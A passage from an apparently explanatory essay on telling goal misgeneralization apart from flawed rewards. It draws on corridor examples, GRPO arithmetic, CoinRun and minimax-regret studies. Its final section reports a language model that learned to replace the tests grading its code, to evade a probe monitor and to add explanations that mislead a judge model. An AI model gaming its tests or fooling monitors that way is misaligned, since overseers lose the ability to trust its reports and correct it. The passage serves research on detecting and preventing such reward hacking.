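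To test whether these choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the rest, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were therefore largely consistent, so it makes sense to ask what they had learned to value.

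Agents trained in two stages kept much of what they had learned in the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher in the two-stage agents than in comparable agents that had never trained on those features.

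The order of the stages mattered mainly when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a target, and then stops. The table shows a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0 and the target is 1.

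| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on the red diamond, red is already worth 0.50, so a red cross starts halfway to the target. The second stage adds 0.25 each to red and cross, and nothing lowers the value of diamond. The real agents showed the same pattern. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

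Brown and Young's full model, fitted only to one-stage agents, predicted the choices of two-stage agents far better than chance. On the full data, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as one that included it, so order explains only a small part of the variation. A version that considered only the last stage did much worse. Each agent had a single seed, and all used the same kind of network and training method, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer to other systems.

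The second stage of the experiment also changed both which object was in the maze and which object earned reward, so the two stages are not a reward-only pair. Without distractors, the agents never encountered their old goal again and could not learn that it no longer earned reward. When developers correct a reward, the old target usually stays in the environment, so further training can lower the value the agent places on it.

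Even then, correcting the reward late is a different intervention from using the right reward throughout. In the corridor, run A's agent goes right with probability 0.14 after two updates. If the designers then switch to R\*, two more updates raise the probability only to 0.35, whereas two updates under R\* from the original start raised it to 0.86. The gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the agent rarely goes right, so the longer the agent has trained with R, the more slowly it recovers at first.

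An investigator who stopped there would find the agent still failing 65 percent of the time under the correct reward and might call this goal misgeneralization, although the flawed reward caused the failure. Late correction tests whether R\* can repair the agent within a given amount of training. The control is a second copy of the failed agent that trains for just as long with R. To find out whether R\* would have prevented the failure, the investigators have to start from the checkpoint before R had any influence.

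## What can retraining show if both rewards agree on everything the agent saw?

If R and R\* assign the same value to every transition in run A, and run B uses the same seed and computation, then run B will repeat run A exactly. The failure will therefore persist whichever of the two rewards the designers intended.

### Why the second run is a copy

The proof takes one update at a time. Both runs start with the same parameters, θ₀, and the same random numbers, so they take the same actions and collect the same first batch. R and R\* agree on every transition in that batch. The training code therefore receives the same data with the same rewards and computes the same new parameters, θ₁. The argument then applies again from θ₁, and so on through the last update. The two final networks are identical, so f_B = f_A. (Here θ has to include everything that the training code carries over between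 updates, such as stored episodes.)

Investigators need to compare the rewards only on run A's transitions, because run B can't diverge from run A until it receives a different reward. Shah and colleagues note that in many reinforcement learning algorithms, the training dataset consists of the transitions used for updates, each with its reward. By that definition, the two runs have the same dataset, and it doesn't record which reward function produced the rewards.

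The proof assumes that the reward affects training only through those numbers. This holds even for the agent that had to visit coloured spheres, which observes its past reward. It doesn't hold if the agent can read the reward function itself. For example, a coding agent might be able to open the folder containing the tests that grade its work. Replacing R with R\* would then change what the agent reads. The proof also requires the computation to be exactly repeatable, which real hardware doesn't always guarantee.

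The five-cell corridor meets the condition if the coin is always in cell 5 during training. The agent can make only six moves, left or right from each of cells 2, 3 and 4. Both the coin reward and the right-end reward give 1 for the move from cell 4 to cell 5 and 0 for the other five moves. If run A's agent always goes right, so does run B's, and f_A = f_B = 1.

A third reward might give 1 for reaching cell 5 and −100 for touching a coin anywhere else. It agrees with the other two on all six moves, so training with it produces the same agent. At test, with the coin in cell 1, this agent fails every episode if the designers wanted it to fetch the coin and passes every episode if they wanted it to keep away from misplaced coins. Training contained no information about which they wanted.

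In the corridor, the rewards agree on every move possible in training. Even with a new seed, run B would therefore be a repeat of run A, and any gap between f_A and f_B would be due to chance. If the rewards agreed only on the moves the agent made in run A, a new seed might lead it to a move where they differ.

### Differences that disappear in the update

Two rewards can also give different numbers and still produce the same training run. Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of response j is

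A_j = (r_j − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If someone multiplies every reward in the group by a positive number a and adds b, the mean becomes a·mean(r) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·std(r). Both a and b then cancel, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves in a few lines. *ViRA* (2026) adds that a and b may differ from one group to the next.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) work through the case of two responses in *GDPO*. Reward pairs of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all yield advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and any tie yields zero for both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

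This can defeat a sensible correction. Suppose R gives 1 to a good answer and 0 to a harmful one. The designers decide that harm should cost much more, so R\* gives the harmful answer −10. In a group of one good and one harmful answer, the update stays the same. It changes if the group also contains a mediocre answer that earns 0 under both rewards:

| Answer | Advantage under R | Advantage under R\* |
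|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.15 | 0.66 |
| Mediocre | −0.58 | 0.49 |
| Harmful | −0.58 | −1.15 |

R\* now encourages the mediocre answer, which R discouraged. Whether the correction does anything therefore depends on which answers turn up together.

The same formula can magnify a trivial difference, so R and R\* can agree to several decimal places and still train the model differently. If 11 of 12 answers tie and the other scores slightly lower, the low answer gets an advantage of −3.32 however small the gap is, according to *ViRA*. By comparison, a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1.

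Other methods cancel a constant shift in the reward but not a change in its scale. Liu and colleagues mention two, Dr. GRPO and the one used for DeepSeek-V3.2, that subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. With these methods, the reward pair (0, 2) produces advantages twice as large as (0, 1). The exact updates in the corridor work the same way. Doubling R\* leaves "go right" as the best policy, but the first update raises the probability of going right from 0.50 to 0.88 instead of 0.73.

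### Shaping keeps the best policy but changes the learning

The targets in the boat race were a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that can't do this. The designers choose a *potential* Φ(s) for each situation s and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. An agent can't profit from going in circles under this scheme, because whatever it gains by climbing to a higher potential it loses on the way back.

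In the corridor, let γ = 1 and let the potential be 0.5 in cell 4, −0.5 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. The two steps to the right end now earn 0.5 each instead of 0 and 1, and the two steps to the left end earn −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 0. All six moves have new rewards, but going right still totals 1 and going left 0. A training method that uses only the episode's total would produce an identical run, but one that learns from individual steps would produce a different run because the agent now gets a nonzero reward on its first move.

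Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied this shaping in Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. He proved that, given the same experiences, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Shaping the reward therefore has the same effect as changing the initial estimates, which the retraining test is supposed to hold fixed. Wiewiora warns that a bad choice of potential can slow learning badly, because an agent with pessimistic initial estimates may need exponentially longer to find the goal. If R\* differs from R by shaping with such a potential, run B can do worse than run A even though the two rewards favour exactly the same policies.

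*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy in tasks where episodes end. If every move in the corridor earned an extra point, the agent could collect more by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 4 than by finishing.

| Change from R to R\* | Best policy in training | Course of training with the same seed |
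|---|---|---|
| New values only on transitions that run A never visited | Can change | Identical |
| Positive rescaling of all rewards | Same | Identical under GRPO; different step sizes in the corridor's simple update |
| Constant added to every answer in a group | Same | Identical under GRPO, with or without the division |
| Potential-based shaping | Same | Usually different if the method learns from single steps |

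### The same ambiguity in inferring rewards

The same ambiguity arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, because many rewards usually explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of the problem. *Representational* ambiguity arises because, in the paper's setting, where episodes don't end, rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the best behaviour in any environment. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the behaviour seen so far is optimal under two rewards that differ by more than scale or an added constant, and observing the agent in the right new environment can remove it.

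Langosco and colleagues cite this work and argue that ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem when a feature of the environment predicts the reward in training but not elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's terms, the ambiguity between the coin and the right end is experimental. Training in corridors where the two rewards disagree would expose it, but swapping one reward for the other in the same corridor cannot.

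Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how much ambiguity about a reward remains even with unlimited data. Knowing the exact total reward of every episode that could occur in an environment still leaves room for some potential-based shaping, and it leaves the reward completely free on transitions that no episode can reach. The coin reward and the right-end reward differ only on such transitions. They also prove that if the environment responds differently to the agent's actions in deployment, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can take essentially any value where the environment has changed. This holds for a broad class of data sources, provided that rewards may depend on an action's outcome.

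A single training run leaves even more open than these theorems suggest. An optimal agent's behavior gives some information about the reward in places it avoids, since a large enough reward there would have attracted it. But a trained network may have avoided a place only because it never tried going there.

Suppose cell 3 has a lever that ends the episode and earns 10 under R\* but nothing under R. If the agent in run A never pulls it, the two rewards agree on everything that happened, and run B is a copy of run A. Yet R\* strongly favours a different policy in the training corridor itself. Clay and colleagues' language models failed to learn the film quotation for the same reason. Calling such a failure goal misgeneralization based on run B would be misleading, because the second agent had no evidence about the lever to generalize from. Another seed might have pulled the lever in the first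 hour.

### Disagreements that are merely rare

Rewards for real tasks seldom agree everywhere, but they may disagree only in unusual cases. Suppose such a case arises independently in one of every 100,000 episodes. A run of n episodes misses it with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/100,000).

| Episodes in run A | Chance that the case never arises |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
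| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

A run of 100,000 episodes contains, on average, one episode where the two rewards disagree, but it has a 37 percent chance of containing none. In that case, retraining under the intended reward with the same seed is certain to reproduce the failure.

The rewards may also disagree about only one action in the rare case. If the agent takes that action one time in ten, the disagreement occurs once in a million episodes, and a run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. How often the agent takes the action also changes as its behavior changes during training.

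When the two rewards disagree during training, the runs separate, but the corrected reward may not have taught the second agent anything important. One slightly different update can make the two runs drift apart much as two runs with different seeds would. With only one pair of runs, we can't distinguish that drift from an effect of the correction.

### Luck and the designer's mistake

Suppose the designers of the corridor trained the agent with the right-end reward by mistake and never moved the coin. The agent goes right during testing, and retraining it with the coin reward changes nothing. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether to call the failure goal misgeneralization.

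One argument for calling such a failure goal misgeneralization is that the mistake in the reward had no effect on training. In the discussion of Shah's quiz about pull requests, a commenter noted that researchers can often find out what reward an unseen situation would have earned by querying the reward function, a reward model or the human labelers. The commenter thought this was irrelevant, because a value that never came up in training has no causal influence on the final model and so can't explain its failures. Shah accepted this as another reason to be sceptical of classifying failures by their objectives. He had earlier made the related point that if feedback is wrong only on inputs that training never included, fixing the feedback process doesn't change the resulting system.

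The identical-run proof shows that correcting the reward would have left every one of the agent's parameters unchanged, so designers who want a better agent have to change something other than the reward.

The objection is that this clears the designers of blame by luck. If 100 teams each train an agent for 100,000 episodes with the same flawed reward, and the flaw matters in one episode per 100,000 on average, about 37 teams will never encounter it. If their agents fail, the failure is bound to persist after retraining. The other teams might get a different test result for the same reward.

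Both sides can cite Shah and colleagues. All the feedback in the corridor was correct, which fits their account of goal misgeneralization, but the right-end reward is a wrong design objective wherever the coin is. The objection is stronger when R is a program, as it is here, than when human judges supply the reward, because anyone can read the program and find the error.

The argument from causal influence is convincing for this agent, but it covers only the reward values. A designer who thinks of the task as "reach the right end" may write the right-end reward and, for the same reason, build corridors where the coin never moves. In that case, the misunderstanding did cause the failure, through the training data. Run B can't help settle the dispute, because its result follows from the proof.

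### Checking the log before paying for a second run

Investigators can check before retraining whether the two rewards agree on everything the agent saw. They save every transition that run A's training code scored, compute its reward under R\*, and compare it with the original reward. If the method is GRPO, they should also compare the advantages within each group, since different rewards may lead to the same update.

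If the two rewards never differ during training, a second run with the same seed would only repeat the first. If they first differ in update 40,001, the two runs are identical through update 40,000. Run B can then start from the checkpoint saved after that update, as long as the investigators also restore the random number generator and everything else the training code carries over. This shortcut is valid because R\* would have trained exactly the same network up to that checkpoint, which is not true when the reward is corrected for a finished agent.

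The number of disagreements doesn't predict f_B. When the coin is in cell 1 once per 100 episodes in the earlier corridor, the two rewards disagree in about 1,000 of 100,000 logged episodes, but the second agent may still learn to go right.

The check also depends on what run A recorded. A log of cell numbers without coin positions is enough to compute the right-end reward but not the coin reward. If R\* requires human judgement, people may be able to score only a sample. If they find no disagreements in 3,000 randomly chosen episodes, they can be 95 percent confident that the rewards disagree in fewer than about one episode in 1,000. Over 100,000 episodes, that still allows up to about 100 disagreements, any of which could make the runs diverge.

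## Does changing the training environments tell more than changing the reward?

If R and R\* agree on everything an agent saw in training, investigators can run an *environment-only test*, in which they keep the reward, train again in different situations and check whether the failure persists. The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization are closer to this test than to retraining under R\*, because the researchers changed the situations but not the reward.

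### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place, and the agent generally ignored it.

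An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they also worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often than that, which suggests the coin still influenced its behavior somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training method and ten seeds, and found their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

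Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They separately counted how often each agent died or got stuck, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, but only within the rightmost 20 percent of the level. Their agent then handled coins placed anywhere in the level.

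Langosco and colleagues used the same reward in all their runs, so the evidence that narrow training caused the failure comes from comparing agents trained on different levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization.

### A different partner and a longer episode

The agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres is a less artificial case, since nobody designed it to fail. In training, the partner sometimes dropped out partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order. At test, Shah and colleagues gave the agent a partner that stayed for the whole episode and always went to a wrong sphere. The agent scored far worse than a random policy, although it received its past rewards as input and could in principle have noticed the penalties.

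Again, the reward was the same in training and at test, but this experiment changed only the test situation. It shows that the agent follows bad partners, but not whether training with more varied partners would have prevented this. The agent's developers had suggested that remedy, and Shah and colleagues tested the general idea of more varied training on CoinRun instead.

One experiment compared training situations in a 14 × 14 grid containing five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no reward themselves. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

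Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, and others on episodes of 100 or 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, and those trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. The researchers trained ten agents for each length and discarded the best and the worst, so the results cover eight per length.

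This is a clean environment-only comparison because the grid and the reward stay the same. It also shows that the two goals don't have to be indistinguishable in training. Even the 25-step agents ate some apples, and none of them ever earned anything for picking up a shield. Their training data therefore contained evidence that separated the two goals, but "always prefer shields" still did well enough.

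### How rare can the distinguishing levels be?

Researchers have since measured what share of training levels must distinguish the two goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a simulated mouse trains in 13 × 13 mazes, and this share, α, ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first of three environments, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of Langosco and colleagues' "keys and chests" game, which rewards the agent only for opening chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels and plentiful at test, where a misgeneralizing agent wastes time collecting more than it needs.

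Rare levels may have no effect because they hardly change a policy's average score. If the coin is in cell 1 of the corridor in one of every 100 episodes, "go right" scores only 0.01 below the best policy under the coin reward. Training that stops at any policy within 0.05 of the best can therefore stop at "go right".

The paper proves the general version. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 and let ε be the shortfall that training tolerates. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training may accept it. The theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible under these conditions.

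As a remedy, the paper proposes judging a policy by its *regret*, the best score any policy could get in a level minus the score this one gets. *Minimax regret* training aims to minimize a policy's regret on the mix of levels where that regret is highest. For "go right", that mix has the coin in cell 1 every time, and the regret is 1. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is within ε of the best score on every mix of the available levels, provided that it can observe which level it is in.

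Practical methods only approximate this. They store levels where the agent's regret seems high and train on those more often. One of them, ACCEL, also makes slightly edited copies of the stored levels. All of them need the best possible score in a level. They can estimate it from the agent's best attempt or calculate it exactly with a program that solves the maze.

| Training method | Share of distinguishing levels at which it worked |
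|---|---|
| Ordinary training on a fixed mix | From about 10% in two environments and about 1% in the dish environment |
| Regret-based methods, cheese in the corner | 1% for all versions, less for some |
| ACCEL with exact best scores, all three environments | Every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 0.001% |

Estimating the best score is a weak point. In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated that score from the agent's own best attempts. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimates were biased, which hurt training.

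These thresholds depend on the training setup. In CoinRun, 2 percent was enough for ordinary training, and Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share. In the dish environment, longer training eventually fixed the failure at a share of 0.1 percent, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The encoding of the maze also mattered. The researchers had given the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, every method was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. An environment-only test can therefore fail because it includes too few new situations, so an investigator who adds 1 percent and sees no improvement has not shown that variety is useless.

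### Four runs in the corridor

The rewards in all these experiments were correct. For a case where the reward and the environment are both flawed, suppose again that the corridor's designers wrote the right-end reward but meant the coin reward. They can fix the reward, vary the coin's position, or do both. In the varied corridor, the coin is in cell 1 in half of the training episodes and in cell 5 in the rest. The agent can see the coin, and every test puts it in cell 1. Suppose also that when both policies score equally well in training, the agent learns "go right", as the CoinRun agent did.

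| Training reward | Coin always in cell 5 | Coin in cell 1 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right-end reward (R) | Goes right and fails | Goes right and fails |
| Coin reward (R\*) | Goes right and fails | Goes to the coin and succeeds |

The original agent is at the top left. Below it, the corrected reward makes no difference because the two rewards agree on every move in that corridor. At the top right, the agent trains with coins in both places, but the right-end reward gives 1 for every walk to the right and an average of only 0.5 for going to the coin. Those averages are reversed at the bottom right, where the designers change both the reward and the environments, and this is the only case in which the failure disappears.

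The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent, even when both are run correctly. An investigator who ran only the retraining test would compare the two runs on the left, see that the failure persists under the correct reward, and usually conclude that the cause is goal misgeneralization. An investigator who ran only the environment-only test would compare the two runs at the top, see that the failure persists in varied corridors, and suspect the reward, because narrow training seems not to be the cause.

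Each is right that one repair isn't enough, but wrong to infer that the thing they repaired was harmless. Either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, so fixing only one of them doesn't prevent it. Correcting the reward lowers the failure rate by 0 in the fixed corridor and by 1 in the varied one, so the effect of the reward depends on the corridor.

Only two of the four runs are still needed. The top-left run already exists, and the bottom-left run would only repeat it. The two runs on the right differ only in reward and use an environment where the rewards disagree.

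I think this is the best argument for changing the environment first. The top-right run still produces a bad agent, but its log is full of episodes in which the agent walked away from the coin and collected the full reward. Anyone who rescores those episodes under R\* will see the designers' error, which did not show up in the log from the original corridor.

Regret-based training would not find the error in the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explicitly assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, and acknowledges that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. Under the right-end reward, "go right" has a regret of 0 wherever the coin is, so the method would not favor levels with a moved coin. If an agent went to a coin in cell 1, its regret would be 1, and the method would concentrate on those levels until the agent stopped going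 to the coin.

### Removing a failure without finding its cause

Changing either the reward or the training environments might be enough to fix OpenAI's racing boat, though neither change is enough alone in the corridor. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) asks whether the boat would have learned to circle forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. Suppose a boat trained on a course without a lagoon doesn't learn to circle, and still races properly when the investigators return it to the original course. The environment-only test has then removed the failure, and by the usual logic the original course caused it.

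But the reward is still wrong, because it is given for hitting targets. The second boat may race past the lagoon only because it never had the chance to learn how much reward circling there would earn. If its developers continued its training on the original course, it could discover the lagoon as the first boat did. A good result after a change of environment could therefore mean either that the reward is correct or that its flaw no longer comes up.

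Changing the training environments can add situations in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behavior, as moving the coin does, or take them away, as removing the lagoon does. Either change can make a failure disappear, but only adding such situations gives the agent evidence about what its designers want, and only if the reward is right in those situations.

A new set of training situations can also make the agent lose skills it had before. In keys and chests, agents that trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse in the ordinary levels, which they had never seen. Investigators should therefore keep some of the old situations in the test set.

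### Somebody has to think of moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary because they had designed the failure around it. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with more diverse training is that developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants instead of asking where its user wants to meet. None of the training examples involved a pandemic, and hardly anyone would have thought to include one.

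A real example involves no reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" Once someone has seen that question, adding an example with no unknowns is an obvious change.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals have the same best policies in every training situation. Adding a new situation can distinguish those two goals but still leave a third goal indistinguishable from one of them.

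In CoinRun, for example, once the coin had moved, the agent might have been heading either right or for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fitted "move right". However, the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, which fitted "move to the wall". Moving the coin could not have revealed this mismatch.

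Automatic search helps with part of the problem. When the mouse's training set contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its random edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. Nobody had to specify which levels mattered, but the researchers had made the cheese's position editable, and the search can't vary a feature that the simulator doesn't include. In small worlds, investigators can test every case, as Brown and Young did with all 276 pairs of objects in their mazes.

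Researchers can also read the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a readable series of checks, in a grid where the goal and the lava never move. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, so the researchers knew what to vary. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. This is closer to a failure of capability than to a wrong goal. Large neural networks are also much harder to read than trees.

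Even a well-chosen situation can't show what the designers wanted. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. This is a failure if the designers wanted it to reach lines but a success if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training reward was correct for both goals.

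## What happened when researchers repeated a run with a corrected reward?

When researchers have repeated a run with a corrected reward, the failure has usually disappeared or become rare. In the best-documented case, a language model learned to cheat on programming problems by replacing the tests that graded it. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained the model with and without the opportunity to cheat, using ten seeds for each set-up (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026). The simplest comparison of a flawed reward with a corrected one comes from a smaller version of the experiment, which they presented in December 2025 with three seeds per set-up.

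### A model that could rewrite its own tests

The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. In the first version, researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each step used 256 answers, 16 per problem, and the model answered without writing out its reasoning first.

An answer earned 0.5 for correctly formatted code and another 3.0 for passing the tests. The grading program ran the tests by calling a function named `run_tests`. The problem text mentioned this name in passing, but not that the model could define its own function with the same name. If the model did this, the grading program called the model's version instead of the real one. Some trained models wrote a function that returned immediately. Others printed results without checking them, or wrote tests that matched their own wrong answers.

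The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. *SimHack* (2026), which studies the same kind of loophole, gives the training reward as

R = 0.5 · 1[compiles] + 3 · 1[passes the real tests or the loophole check],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The intended reward removes the second way to pass:

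R\* = 0.5 · 1[compiles] + 3 · 1[passes the real tests].

A hack earns 3.5 under R, the same as a correct solution, but 0.5 under R\*, the same as any other wrong answer that compiles.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. When trained with the loophole, it began hacking after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained models hacked in about 79 percent of their answers to test problems, compared with about 0 percent for models trained without the loophole. The test problems used other function names, such as `verify_answer`, so the models had learned more than how to write one particular name.

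In another 14 percent of their answers, the models trained with the loophole solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. Whether these answers count as failures depends on the rule the investigators fixed beforehand. f_A is 0.79 if the designers only want working code, and 0.93 if they also want the model to leave the tests alone. In the second case, R\* as written above is incomplete, because it gives a correct solution 3.5 whether or not the model tampered with the tests.

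### The prompts changed too

These runs differed in their prompts as well as their reward. When the researchers closed the loophole, they also removed the mention of the test function from the prompts, and a model that never reads about such a function has little reason to define one. Prompt wording clearly can affect the hacking rate. In one run with the loophole open, the prompt explained that the function would raise an error if any test failed, and the hacking rate was only about 21 percent.

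Another arm of the study comes closer to changing the reward alone. The researchers kept the loophole and the original prompts, but checked every answer against the real tests and subtracted 3.0 from the reward for each hack. A hack then earned 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5, as it would under R\*, and a correct solution still earned 3.5. The match with R\* isn't perfect, because a correct solution can fail faulty tests that the model wrote itself. With this penalty, the hacking rate stayed at about 0 percent.

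| Training prompts | Flawed reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the test function | 79% | About 0% |
| Don't mention it | Not tried | About 0% |

The top row gives the comparison needed for the retraining test, and it indicates that nearly all of the hacking was due to the reward. A result in the empty cell would show whether the hint in the prompt was also necessary. Without the hint, the model might never have defined a test function, and the flaw in R would have stayed hidden.

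The models in the penalty arm solved more of the test problems than the models trained without the loophole, so their low hacking rate was also not due to a failure to learn. The higher solve rate surprised the researchers, who couldn't explain it.

### Deleting the hacks is not the same correction

The researchers also tried *screening*, which removes hacks from the update instead of penalizing them. Even with a perfect check for hacks, the screened models hacked in 0.9 percent of their answers by the end of training, and attempts to replace the tests kept becoming more frequent during training. The larger study ran for 400 steps, and four of ten seeds developed hacking despite perfect screening. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers.

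To see how the two corrections differ, take a group of four answers to one problem: a correct solution, a hack and two ordinary wrong answers. GRPO would give them these advantages:

| Answer | Flawed reward | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.87 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| Hack | 0.87 | −0.50 | No update |
| Each wrong answer | −0.87 | −0.50 | −0.58 |

The penalty makes the model less likely to use the hack in future. Screening does not change that likelihood, so the model never learns that hacking is bad, as the researchers note.

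Screening may also make replacing the tests look better than it is. Suppose the model solves 20 problems in 100 whether or not it replaces the tests. Ordinary answers then earn an average of 1.1. Suppose also that among 100 answers that replace the tests, 70 of the 80 wrong ones pass the model's own version. Screening deletes those 70. The remaining 20 correct and 10 wrong answers earn an average of 2.5, so the model learns from a sample in which replacing the tests is correlated with success.

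This matters for the retraining test because deleting bad data is an obvious way to correct a reward. Almost all the rewards the screened models received matched what R\* would have given. An investigator who treated screening as run B might therefore see hacking emerge, conclude that the failure persists under correct feedback, and call it goal misgeneralization. The penalty arm leads to the opposite conclusion because R\* scores the hacks as well as the other answers. A valid run B has to include the episodes that R scored wrongly and score them correctly.

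### Corrections that are only partly right

Outside an experiment, developers rarely have a perfect check for hacks. To imitate an imperfect one, the researchers reversed a random share of the perfect check's results. With 90 percent accuracy and the same penalty of 3.0, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the hacking rate averaged 15 percent across the three.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Nine hacks in ten now earn 0.5, but the tenth still earns 3.5, for an average of

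0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5, so training still favours hacking over being wrong. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4.0 would reduce the average reward for a hack to −0.1. If the check has accuracy a and the penalty is P, a hack earns 3.5 − aP on average, while a wrong answer, which sometimes sets off the check too, earns 0.5 − (1 − a)P. Hacking is therefore worse than an ordinary wrong answer only if P is greater than 3/(2a − 1), which is 3.75 at 90 percent accuracy and 7.5 at 70 percent. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from correct solutions that the check wrongly flags.

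Even a hack that earns more than a wrong answer may earn less than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues estimate that honest attempts earned an average reward of about 1.25 under the 90 percent check, since the model solved about 35 percent of the problems by the time hacking began. By the same calculation, hacking earns more than an honest attempt on problems that the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. With the flawed reward unchanged and no check, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard problems but in only 60 percent of runs on an easier set. An environment-only test would therefore attribute part of the failure to the choice of problems.

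This weakened check makes random errors, but realistic checks make systematic ones that a model can learn to exploit during training. One such check is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. The first version of the study used a probe trained on examples of the same kind of cheating, and a penalty based on it kept hacking at 0 percent in all three seeds. In the larger study, Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on other forms of deception, and the models learned to hack in most runs. The models first found hacks that the probe missed, and later their internal activity changed so that the probe missed more of them.

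The models also learned to mislead a second language model acting as a judge. They added sections explaining the code after 5 percent of hacks in unmonitored runs and after 29 percent in runs where the judge penalized hacks. The judge was slightly worse at catching hacks that came with these explanations.

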